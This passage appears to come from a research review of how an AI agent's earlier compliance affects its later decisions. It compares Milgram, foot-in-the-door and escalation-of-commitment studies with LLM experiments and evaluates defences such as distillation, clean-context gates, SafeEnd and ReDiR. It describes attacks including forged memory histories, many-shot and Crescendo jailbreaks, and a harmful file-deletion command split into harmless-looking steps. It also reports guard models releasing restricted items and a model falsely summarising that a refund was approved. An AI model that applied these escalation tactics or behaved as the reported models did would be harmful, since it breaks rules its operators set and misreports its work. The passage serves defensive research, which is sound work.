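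The evidence that reasoning helps is limited. Tian and colleagues' lookalike affected Nemotron-3.5 less when thinking was on, but the model still broke the rule in most of its customer-service runs after a correct precedent. In Menon and colleagues' stock simulation, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered after the shorter drifted record but not after the longer one.

*Risky-Bench* (2026) measures how reasoning changed the success rate of attacks on four agents in three kinds of deployment. One type of attack forges past interactions in the agent's memory. For one agent, reasoning lowered this attack's success rate by 8 points in all three deployments. For the others, it raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The suggested explanation is that reasoning helps the agent notice inconsistencies in the forged history. If that is right, the benefit may not extend to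 an agent's own earlier compliance, because the record of that compliance is real.

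## Stepwise obedience and escalating commitment in people

Many of the terms used for precedent in agents, such as foot-in-the-door, commitment and consistency, come from social psychology experiments on people. The best-known ones date from the 1960s and 1970s. The participants faced something like an agent's situation partway through a trajectory, but they also had memories, reputations and feelings about what they had already done.

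### Small requests to strangers

In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in California and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes listing every household product. Of the women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who had not been called before.

Two further groups separated the effect of complying from the effect of an earlier call. Some women had agreed to answer the questions, but the caller never asked them, and 33.3% of this group accepted the visit. Others had only heard the caller describe his organisation, and 27.8% accepted. This last group is the fairest control because it had an earlier call but no request, so the effect of complying was about 25 percentage points. Each group had only 36 women, so the smaller gaps could easily be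 due to chance.

In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Only 16.7% agreed when this was the first request. Two weeks earlier, someone else had asked another group to display a small sign about safe driving, and 76% of that group agreed to the large one. When the earlier request had a different topic, a different form or both, a little under half agreed.

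*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that meta-analyses tend to find small effects and that no later study has found an effect as large as the original study's. It also describes a direct replication in Ukraine and Poland. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 the effect was not significant in either country.

The usual explanation for why agreeing to one request makes people more likely to agree to the next is self-perception, meaning that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Someone who has helped a campaign concludes that they are the kind of person who helps campaigns. If so, refusing one request should make people less likely to agree to the next. Snyder and Cunningham tested this in *To comply or not comply* (1975). They asked 30 people to answer 8 survey questions, which almost everyone will do, and 32 others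 to answer 50, which almost everyone will refuse. A different organisation then asked both groups to answer 30 questions. Compared with people who had received no earlier request, the first group agreed more often and the second less often. In the door-in-the-face technique, a refusal makes later agreement more likely, but there the same person returns with a smaller request, which can look like a concession.

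Self-perception remains disputed. Dolinski (2009) concluded that his own results seriously challenged it as an explanation of the foot-in-the-door technique.

### Milgram's thirty switches

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what he told them was a memory study at Yale University. Each man played a teacher who read word pairs to a learner, actually an accomplice, in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to announce the voltage and press the next of 30 switches on a shock generator, which rose from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The learner received no shocks, but each teacher felt a 45-volt sample and believed the machine was real.

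At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter used up to four fixed prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". He ended the session if the teacher still refused after the fourth. Beforehand, 14 psychology students had predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would continue to 450 volts. Of the 40 men in the experiment, 26 did, and none stopped before 300. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered, which suggests they had serious doubts about what they were doing.

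The table shows when the other 14 refused. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Shock refused | Men still taking part | Refused | Refusal rate | Expected refusals if nobody's willingness changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 volts | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 4.7 |
| 330 volts | 35 | 4 | 11.4% | 3.1 |
| 345 volts | 31 | 2 | 6.5% | 2.1 |
| 360 volts | 29 | 1 | 3.4% | 1.4 |
| 375 volts | 28 | 1 | 3.6% | 0.9 |
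| 390 volts | 27 | 1 | 3.7% | 0.6 |
| 405 to 450 volts (four steps) | 26 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 |

The refusal rate fell as the shocks got stronger, but it can fall without a precedent effect, in which each shock makes the next one easier to give. Suppose that 26 of the men would never have refused, and that each of the other 14 had a one-in-three chance of refusing at every step after 300 volts, whatever he had done before. The rate would then fall because the reluctant men leave early and the willing ones remain. The last column shows the numbers this would produce, which are close to what happened. The one-in-three figure comes from fitting the data, so the match is not evidence for this account. The learner also fell silent after 315 volts, which may have made it easier to continue.

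The 1963 study did not test whether men would press the 450-volt switch without first pressing the 29 lower ones. It therefore shows how far people will go when the steps are small and an authority insists, but not how much the small steps contributed.

Ethical concerns have made full replications difficult. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger partly solved this problem by repeating a version of the experiment in which the learner first protests aloud at 150 volts, and stopping there. According to the magazine *The Psychologist*, 79% of Milgram's participants who went beyond 150 volts continued to 450. In Burger's study, 70% were willing to go beyond 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in the 1960s. If 79% of that 70% had continued to the end, about 55% of all his participants would have reached 450 volts.

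The Psychologist describes 150 volts as almost a point of no return. People who have overridden one protest may feel committed, but it is equally possible that anyone who ignores the first protest is the sort of person who would ignore later ones.

### Staw's failing investment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw studied people who had already made a bad decision. Business students played a financial executive who had to give $10 million in research funds to one of a company's two divisions. After reading how the chosen division had done over the next five years, they divided another $20 million between the two. Some participants had made the first choice themselves, while others read that a predecessor had made it. In each group, some read that the choice had turned out well and others that it had turned out badly.

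Participants responsible for a failing choice gave the division they had chosen about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave the originally chosen division about $8 million to $9 million. Researchers call this tendency escalation of commitment and have since used it to explain why large projects such as the Shoreham nuclear power plant and Denver's airport continued despite mounting problems.

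Staw's comparison has a weakness that also affects studies of agents. Participants who made the first choice presumably picked the division they thought was better, so they may have had more confidence in it later for reasons unrelated to responsibility. But that confidence should also have raised their investment when the division did well, and in that case their investment differed by less than $1 million from that of participants who had not made the first choice.

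### Why people carry on

Self-perception is one of several explanations for these results. Another is cognitive dissonance, a theory Leon Festinger proposed in the 1950s. It holds that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and often relieve it by changing the beliefs. A teacher in Milgram's experiment who refuses at 315 volts has to ask himself why 300 was acceptable, and continuing lets him avoid the question. Small steps make the question harder to answer because each step differs little from the last.

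Staw argued that people who had chosen the failing division put more money into it out of self-justification, to show themselves or others that the choice had been sound. Other researchers emphasise the money already spent or the feeling that a project is nearly complete.

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific aims and believed the research was worthwhile. Milgram notes that performance changed in later versions that he separated from the university, so the setting did matter. On Haslam and Reicher's account, the earlier shocks need not cause the later ones, because both follow from the participant's belief in the project. Similarly, a persuasive cover story can make an agent comply at step 3 and again at step 9.

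### Models as Milgram's participants

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, used OpenAI models to simulate Milgram's participants. Their program wrote a document describing the procedure and a participant, and the model wrote what the participant did at each step. A second prompt classified the action as a shock or not, and the program added the experimenter's reaction to the record before the next step. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 went to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40.

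The difference between 75% and 65% is within sampling error. But the model had very probably read about Milgram's study during training, as the researchers acknowledge, so they also wrote a new scenario with a different kind of harmful order.

Whatever explains the match, the experiment measures how well a model predicts people's behavior. The model was writing a story about Ms. Wagner, not deciding whether to press a switch itself, so its 75% result is weak evidence of how often an agent would obey. A story in which a character has already obeyed 20 times also naturally continues with her obeying again. Like Milgram's study, the simulation had no group that started at the last step.

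A model's simulation of people can also differ sharply from how real people behave. Aher and colleagues asked simulated people general-knowledge questions, such as the melting point of aluminium. With several newer models, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer, which few real people could.

### Models as Staw's investors

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including escalation of commitment. In each test, a model separately answered two versions of a management decision, a control and one with a detail meant to trigger the bias. Every bias appeared in at least some of the models, though a few of the 20 would likely lean the expected way by chance.

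The score they used also doesn't show the absolute size of an effect. In the simplest case, it divides the difference between the two answers by the larger one, so an increase from 10% to 20% gets the same score as an increase from 40% to 80%.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, followed Staw's design more closely, using OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Their first study gave the model Staw's scenario, with its original dates of 1967 and 1972, in 2,000 runs. To make the model feel responsible, they told it that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on its judgement. The table shows how much of the $20 million the model gave to the division that had received the first investment.

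| Who made the first investment | Result | Average amount to the same division |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Bad | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | Bad | $5.18 million |
| o4-mini | Good | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Good | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from the failing division, and it moved slightly more when it had made the bad choice itself. Staw's participants did the opposite. In 500 runs where its own choice had failed, o4-mini never gave that division more than $8 million. This result calls for caution because Staw's experiment is a standard textbook example, and a model that recognises it may give the textbook answer, which is to ignore money already spent. An unfamiliar scenario would help to rule this out, as in the Milgram simulation.

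In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and planned to put more money into the failing division. It did not support his plan in any of 500 runs. The other results are hard to interpret. The model endorsed moving money away from a successful division 86% of the time but away from a failing one only 13% of the time, which contradicts its choices in the first study. Barkett and colleagues report that the model supported escalation in 26% of cases overall, but this figure includes cases in which it supported moving money to the other division.

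In each of the third study's 500 runs, two copies of o4-mini were responsible for a failing investment and exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding what to do about it. They escalated their commitment in 46.2% of runs when one copy made the decision and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when the two were equals.

This is the most striking result, but the reported figures have problems. In both conditions, the average share given to one of the divisions is identical to the escalation rate. The overall average is reported as 0.487, but it should be about 0.73, since the two groups are about equal in size and average 0.462 and 0.992. The study also has no runs with a successful investment, so it can't show whether discussion makes the agents defend failing choices or settle on one division whatever the evidence. Two copies that tend to agree with whichever proposal comes first would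 settle on one division in this way.

In the fourth study, o4-mini played a vice-president who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, he was going through a divorce, and he had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in more than 97% of runs.

Barkett and colleagues compare this with an even split rather than with the result for a neutral character given the same finances, so the effect of the character's history is unknown. The model also made no earlier decision in this study. The prompt described a man with a financial interest in one division, and the model chose what such a man might choose. The result is less solid than the 2,000 runs make it look, because at least half of them gave one of two answers. The median and lower quartile are both 64.61%,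 and the upper quartile and maximum are both 83.60%.

OpenAI has replaced o4-mini several times. For 2026 models, the closest evidence comes from requests made in stages and from experiments in which a model takes over a run that has already drifted, but neither reproduces Staw's comparison between one's own decision and a predecessor's.

### Where people and models differ

| Feature | A person | A model |
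|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier steps | Memory, which outlasts the session | Text in the context, which a harness can delete, shorten or rewrite |
| Who took those steps | The person | The model, another model or an experimenter |
| Cost already paid | Money, effort or distress | None to the model, though files and accounts may have changed |
| Reputation | Follows the person afterwards | Only what the prompt describes |
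| Repeating the decision | Memory of the first attempt gets in the way | An experimenter can rerun the same step thousands of times |

Of the findings in people, the effect of similarity carries over best to models. The foot-in-the-door effect was strongest when the two requests shared a topic and a form, and close resemblance also mattered in Tian and colleagues' guards. But even an unrelated first request raised people's agreement from about 17% to nearly half, whereas a harmless first question did not make the models in Jordan's experiments noticeably more compliant. If that difference holds more widely, earlier compliance may affect a narrower range of later requests in models than in people.

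Self-perception is the easiest of the psychological explanations to apply to a model because it doesn't require feelings. It corresponds to the inference account of precedent, and both predict that an agent's own actions influence it more than someone else's do. This prediction held for most of Tian and colleagues' guards, but it did not clearly hold when Arike and colleagues swapped records between models.

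Dissonance and self-justification are harder to apply to models, since both depend on a discomfort or a reputation that a model may not have. Staw's central prediction was that responsibility for a failing choice increases investment in it, but responsibility decreased investment in o4-mini's solo decisions. The models that kept the wrong stocks in Menon and colleagues' simulation don't support the prediction either, since a model trying to justify the earlier purchases would have bought more of the same stocks.

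Gradual escalation may work on models for a simpler reason than dissonance. Each new step looks almost exactly like the previous one, which is when copying is easiest. An experimenter could measure the effect of escalation on a model by adding the comparison group that Milgram lacked. Some runs would present only the last step, and others would present it after a record of the agent taking all the earlier ones. Because the experimenter writes the record, no reluctant participants drop out along the way, and the experimenter can measure the change in willingness directly.

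The biggest practical difference between people and AI agents here is memory. Freedman and Fraser's participants still showed the effect of their earlier compliance two weeks later, when a different person made the request, but a developer can remove a bad precedent from an agent's context before its next decision.

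## Training and run-time measures against precedent

Deleting an agent's earlier steps would remove any precedent they set, but the agent often needs those steps to finish its task. When Li and colleagues blanked out models' earlier replies, some conversations that had succeeded now failed. Most measures against precedent therefore keep the record and try to weaken its influence on the next decision. Some do this in training, while others change what the model reads at run time or check a decision before the harness carries it out.

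Two training measures described earlier address parts of this problem. Ackerman and Panickssery trained a small model to refuse after dozens of invented harmful examples, and Wan and colleagues trained models to repeat themselves less in ordinary tasks. Neither measure directly helps when the agent's earlier step was correct.

### Paired Decision Distillation

Tian and colleagues developed Paired Decision Distillation to fix a failure they had found in small guard models, which correctly release a lookalike and then also release a similar item that is still restricted. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The precedent effect is hard to train against directly because it is a difference between two sampled rates, so the researchers trained the guards to copy a model that barely shows the effect.

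The 384 generated training queues each contain a restricted record and a lookalike whose restriction has been lifted. The lookalike comes first in some queues and second in others. Each queue also has a mirror in which the restricted record's own restriction has been lifted. The right decision is to keep that record in one conversation and delete it in the other, so a student can't succeed by memorising the record.

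The teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, worked through every queue and mirror once, and its replies became the training targets. The generator's labels determine which items enter a queue but aren't used as targets, so a student would also learn the teacher's mistakes. To limit this, the procedure stops before training if the teacher releases more than 19 of the 384 restricted items, about 5%. A filter also drops conversations in which a reply isn't a single valid tool call. The final set had 2,808 examples, four per conversation, which implies that 702 of the 768 conversations passed the filter.

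The four examples come from the turns at which the teacher decides on the lookalike, on the restricted item and on one ordinary item, and a turn at which it moves on to the next item. In simplified notation, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\sum_{t \in S(h)} \log \pi_\theta\!\left(a^{T}_t \mid h_{<t},\, x_t\right)\right]$$

where $h$ is a teacher conversation that passed the filter, $S(h)$ is the set of four turns, $x_t$ is the item at turn $t$ and $a^{T}_t$ is the teacher's reply. The term $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives that reply after reading the conversation so far. The loss is low when the student, having read a history in which the lookalike was released, still finds the teacher's refusal to release the restricted item likely.

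Training leaves the guard's original weights $W_0$ alone and changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights:

$$W = W_0 + 2BA$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ have rank 16, so they have far fewer entries than $W_0$. Removing the second term restores the original guard. A trained guard still uses its usual prompt and makes one model call per item.

A guard could pass a test on restricted items by refusing everything. Tian and colleagues therefore accept a student only if it completes ordinary items, and asks the user about them, at about the same rate as the untrained guard. In a later check, all eleven students released the lookalike at least as often as before training.

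### Safe rates before and after

The table shows the safe rate after a lookalike, and the share of the precedent effect that training removed on two kinds of task left out of training, timesheets and work orders.

| Model | Safe rate before | Safe rate after | Effect removed on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 47.1% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 52.1% | 100.0% | 8.7% |
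| GLM-4.7-Flash | 67.2% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.8% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.6% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 82.8% | 100.0% | no clear effect to remove |
| granite-4.2-8B | 85.9% | 100.0% | 100% (pooled with the two Qwen3.5 models) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 85.9% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Jais-3-7B | 90.9% | 100.0% | 36.4% |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 94.7% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 96.2% | 99.99% | 96.0% |

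The rates before training come from the main experiment, and the rates after training come from new queues. This difference hardly affects the comparison, because the untrained Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and granite had safe rates of 73%, 79% and 82% on new queues.

The students also stopped breaking the rules in runs without a lookalike. Nemotron-Cascade-2 released the forbidden item in about a quarter of these runs before training and never did so afterward. Some of the gain on the trained tasks must therefore come from learning the rules of those tasks, so the new tasks are a better test of whether the guard stopped relying on its earlier decision.

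Nemotron-Cascade-2 failed that test. A lookalike raised its violations on the new tasks by 23 points before training and, going by the reported share, by about 21 points afterwards. The low figure for Jais-3-7B means much less, because its untrained effect on those tasks was only 0.4 points. All the tasks come from one generator and share a pattern in which a named authority can lift a limit, so even the successes don't show how a student would handle a real company's files.

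The students stayed within the preset margins on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and on XSTest, which measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. MiniCPM5-2B's refusals on XSTest fell by 11.6 points. Results were weaker on instruction following, where GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.1 points. The interval was 0.6 to 7.6, so the loss may exceed the 5-point margin. One of two runs for Qwen3.5-4B was also inconclusive.

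### What the method depends on

Tian and colleagues repeated the training on three students with one part changed at a time. The table gives safe rates after a lookalike.

| Student | Untrained | Full method | No released lookalike in training | Actions of an affected teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3% | 100.0% | 93.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.3% | 100.0% | 97.7% | 36.5% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 81.8% | 100.0% | 42.1% | 38.5% |

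Without the lookalike, the two Qwen models kept most of the benefit, but granite became far less safe than with no training at all. The researchers don't say why. Granite no longer saw a permitted and a forbidden item of the same kind in one conversation, so it may have learned how to handle such items in general without learning to tell them apart. A developer who trained granite this way and tested it only on queues without lookalikes might not notice that it had become less safe.

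The affected teacher was Nemotron-3.5, whose students also violated in some runs without a lookalike. Nemotron-3.5 releases so many restricted items that the 5% limit would almost certainly have stopped the procedure. Applying the loss to every teacher turn instead of four gave safe rates of 99.8% to 100% but made training take more than four times as long. With four turns, training a small guard took well under an hour on one graphics card, and training the largest guard took about a day.

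The students learned from the teacher's histories, which contain almost no violations. In use, a guard reads its own history, and if it releases a forbidden item, it faces a situation that training barely covered. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to safety training that shows reasoning models only examples of sound reasoning. For this reason, Self-ReSET trains a model on its own unsafe openings.

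### Checks and edits at run time

Tian and colleagues compared distillation with five fixes that leave the weights unchanged. A status lookup is a tool that returns each item's true status to the guard. A clean-context gate allows a release only if the same model, shown the item in a fresh context, also judges it permitted. A leave-one-out gate deletes a few earlier items and blocks the release if the guard's decision flips. A third-party record attributes the release of the lookalike to someone else, as in the rewritten histories described earlier. The last fix is a prompt sentence that instructs the guard to check each item's status.

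| Fix | What it adds | Precedent effect removed | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status lookup | True status of each item, and a round trip to fetch it | At least 54% in each of eight models | Two models failed the check on completing ordinary items; carried over to new tasks in three of four models |
| Clean-context gate | One model call per release | 64% or more in six of seven models, none in granite-4.2-8B | More questions to the user; carried over to new tasks in three of five models |
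| Leave-one-out gate | Extra model calls | 59% to 95% in four models | Qwen3.5-9B asked the user more; Nemotron-Cascade-2 failed the check on ordinary items |
| Third-party record | A rewritten history | Most of it in six of seven models | Did not carry over to timesheets |
| Reminder prompt | A longer prompt | Most of it in one test, not effective in another | More questions to the user |

The status lookup has the same drawback as writing the status beside each item, since a system that already has the status doesn't need to query the guard. The lookup didn't help every model. Tian and colleagues left Nemotron-3.5 out of the test on new tasks because that model committed more violations with the lookup in runs without a lookalike.

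The clean-context gate is the closest to a direct remedy, because the model makes its second judgement without the precedent in context. The gate's prompt is short, at 657 to 808 characters, but a guard that releases nine items in a queue of ten makes nine extra calls. The gate can't help when the model misjudges an item even without the precedent. Granite's extra violations passed the gate, so Granite must have judged many of those items permitted even in a fresh context.

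*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) offers some support for making the second judgement outside the session. In its experiments, models wrote short stories about moral dilemmas and then rated how harmful the stories were. They rated their own stories more favourably than identical ones attributed to another model. A guard that reviews its own release within the same session may be similarly lenient, though the experiments measured ratings of text, not decisions about actions.

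The leave-one-out gate worked on granite, but it also blocked violations that had nothing to do with a precedent, so part of its benefit there may come from general caution. In some models, a record attributing an ordinary item to a batch job lowered violations by itself, so the third-party record does more than remove the guard's authorship of the earlier release. The reminder prompt was the least dependable of the five measures. It worked on three models with one set of queues but failed on the same three with another.

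### SafeEnd

Chen and colleagues found that a single example of a refusal works best when it comes last, and they based a defence called SafeEnd on this finding. SafeEnd appends the same example after every question, whatever the model or attack. The next table shows the success rates on the HarmBench requests for attacks with 32 harmful examples and for Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over several turns.

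| Model | Many-shot | Many-shot with SafeEnd | Crescendo | Crescendo with SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0.0% |

The defence did not weaken as attackers added up to 256 examples. Attack success rates stayed at or below about 4% on the two small models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Without the defence, they reached 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Another defence, which puts ten safety examples in the prompt, lowered the many-shot success rate on Llama only to 55.0%, so the position of safety examples matters more than their number.

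The results are strikingly uniform. Many-shot attacks still succeeded about 4% of the time, whatever their success rate had been before. The two multi-turn attacks fell to 0.0% on every model and both sets of requests, although one of them had succeeded every time on GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues report an average of 2.8% for Llama across eight tests, but the eight figures average 2.3%. An independent replication would be valuable before anyone relies on the 0.0% results.

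SafeEnd barely changed Llama's ordinary usefulness. The model's average score on seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. A competing method that fine-tunes the model raised those refusals to 28.0%. SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to a question with 64 harmful examples.

All of this concerns chat. In an agent, the harness would have to append the example before every step. If it left the copies in the record, refusals would accumulate, and *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* found that this can make an agent refuse legitimate tasks too. The harness could delete each copy after use. But an example of refusing an unrelated harmful request may not help much when a guard believes a manager approved the refund, because the guard doesn't think it is doing anything wrong.

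*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the same position within a single answer. It inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through the answer, which restores the model's refusal even after a jailbreak has produced harmful text. SafeThink's inserted phrase has a similar effect on a reasoning trace.

### Trajectory-conditioned action generation

Dai and colleagues trained a component called ReDiR to notice harmful tasks split into harmless-looking pieces. In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that returns the text of a delete command, then for one that returns the path of the computer's root folder, and finally asks the agent to join the two outputs and run the result.

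Dai and colleagues build their training data from harmful runs by the same base model. They cut each run between the user's final request and the agent's answer, and discard runs in which the harm has already happened by then. For the training target, they give the model an explicit statement of the objective, sample several responses, and keep one that safely ends the task in the agent's own action format.

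The training correction depends on what the model does with the split-up version. If the model already stops safely, it gets no correction. If it decides to stop but fails to issue a valid stop action, training corrects only the action. In all other cases, training corrects the whole response. A second loss term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless tasks close to the original.

Training changes only a small adapter and eight query vectors. Before each action, the model reads the trajectory with the adapter on and produces eight vectors that summarise the risk. The adapter then switches off, and the unchanged model writes its action with those vectors added to its input.

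The researchers trained on 55 file-system tasks. Their headline attack success rates of under 8% include those tasks, so the 295 tasks in eight other tool domains are a fairer test. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on those 295 tasks. MAGE, one of the rival methods, keeps a separate safety memory and uses it to check each action. ToolShield gives the agent lessons from exploring its tools beforehand.

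| Model | No defence | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 51.9% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 26.1% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 49.2% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

ReDiR protected less well against other attacks. On AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the results that tools return, it reduced the attack success rate against Qwen3.5-9B only from 20.7% to 13.1%, while MAGE reduced it to 1.2%. But MAGE also lowered the share of useful work from 83.5% to 69.1%, whereas ReDiR raised it to 88.7%. On the other two models, ReDiR lowered usefulness by one to two points. It refused none of 50 harmless tasks, though its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 6%, and it made each action 16% to 24% slower.

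Dai and colleagues tested the effect of long records by inserting up to eight harmless requests, with real tool calls, before the harmful one. Overall attack success stayed between 6.7% and 10.0%, which they take as evidence that padding doesn't dilute the signal. On file-system tasks, however, it rose from none of ten to two or three of ten in every padded condition. With so few tasks this could be chance, but file systems were the domain the model had trained on.

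ReDiR worked best when the model supplied its own training targets. Targets from Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model, left a success rate of 36.7% on a set of 30 tasks, compared with 0% for the model's own targets. This seems to conflict with Paired Decision Distillation, where a single outside teacher worked well. The difference may be that distillation changes the model that writes the action, while ReDiR only steers a frozen model with eight vectors, and it is easier to steer a model towards something it would already write.

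Every record ReDiR uses includes the agent's earlier compliance, but the experiments don't isolate its effect because they have no matched runs in which someone else took the earlier steps. The researchers also discard runs in which the harm has already happened, so the method provides no training for the situation that continuation evaluations create, where the agent should both stop and repair the damage.

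### Frontier models and control of the history

Paired Decision Distillation and ReDiR both need access to a model's weights, and they were tested only on open models with at most about 36 billion parameters. Developers of frontier models could apply either method to their own systems, but these tests don't show whether it would work. SafeEnd doesn't need access to the weights, and its tests on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the closest thing to a frontier result, though both models are now old and neither was tested as an agent.

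Customers of a hosted model can build a clean-context gate, a status lookup or a reminder prompt themselves, but fixes that rewrite or delete past turns are becoming harder to apply. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, new accounts can no longer edit the messages, tools or system prompt around a reasoning block during a conversation with several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the rule covers all accounts. The rule is meant to stop others from distilling the models, and Anthropic still supports some legitimate changes, but a third-party record or a leave-one-out gate depends on the kind of edit it restricts.

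Where a harness can still shorten the record, it can do so with summaries. The one-sentence summaries that Huang and colleagues tested cut the context to about an eighth of its size with little loss of quality. The researchers didn't test refusals, though, and a summary can preserve a precedent in a worse form. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, wrote in its closing summary that a manager had approved a refund when none had. If a harness kept only that summary, every later step would see the false approval but not the evidence of the mistake.
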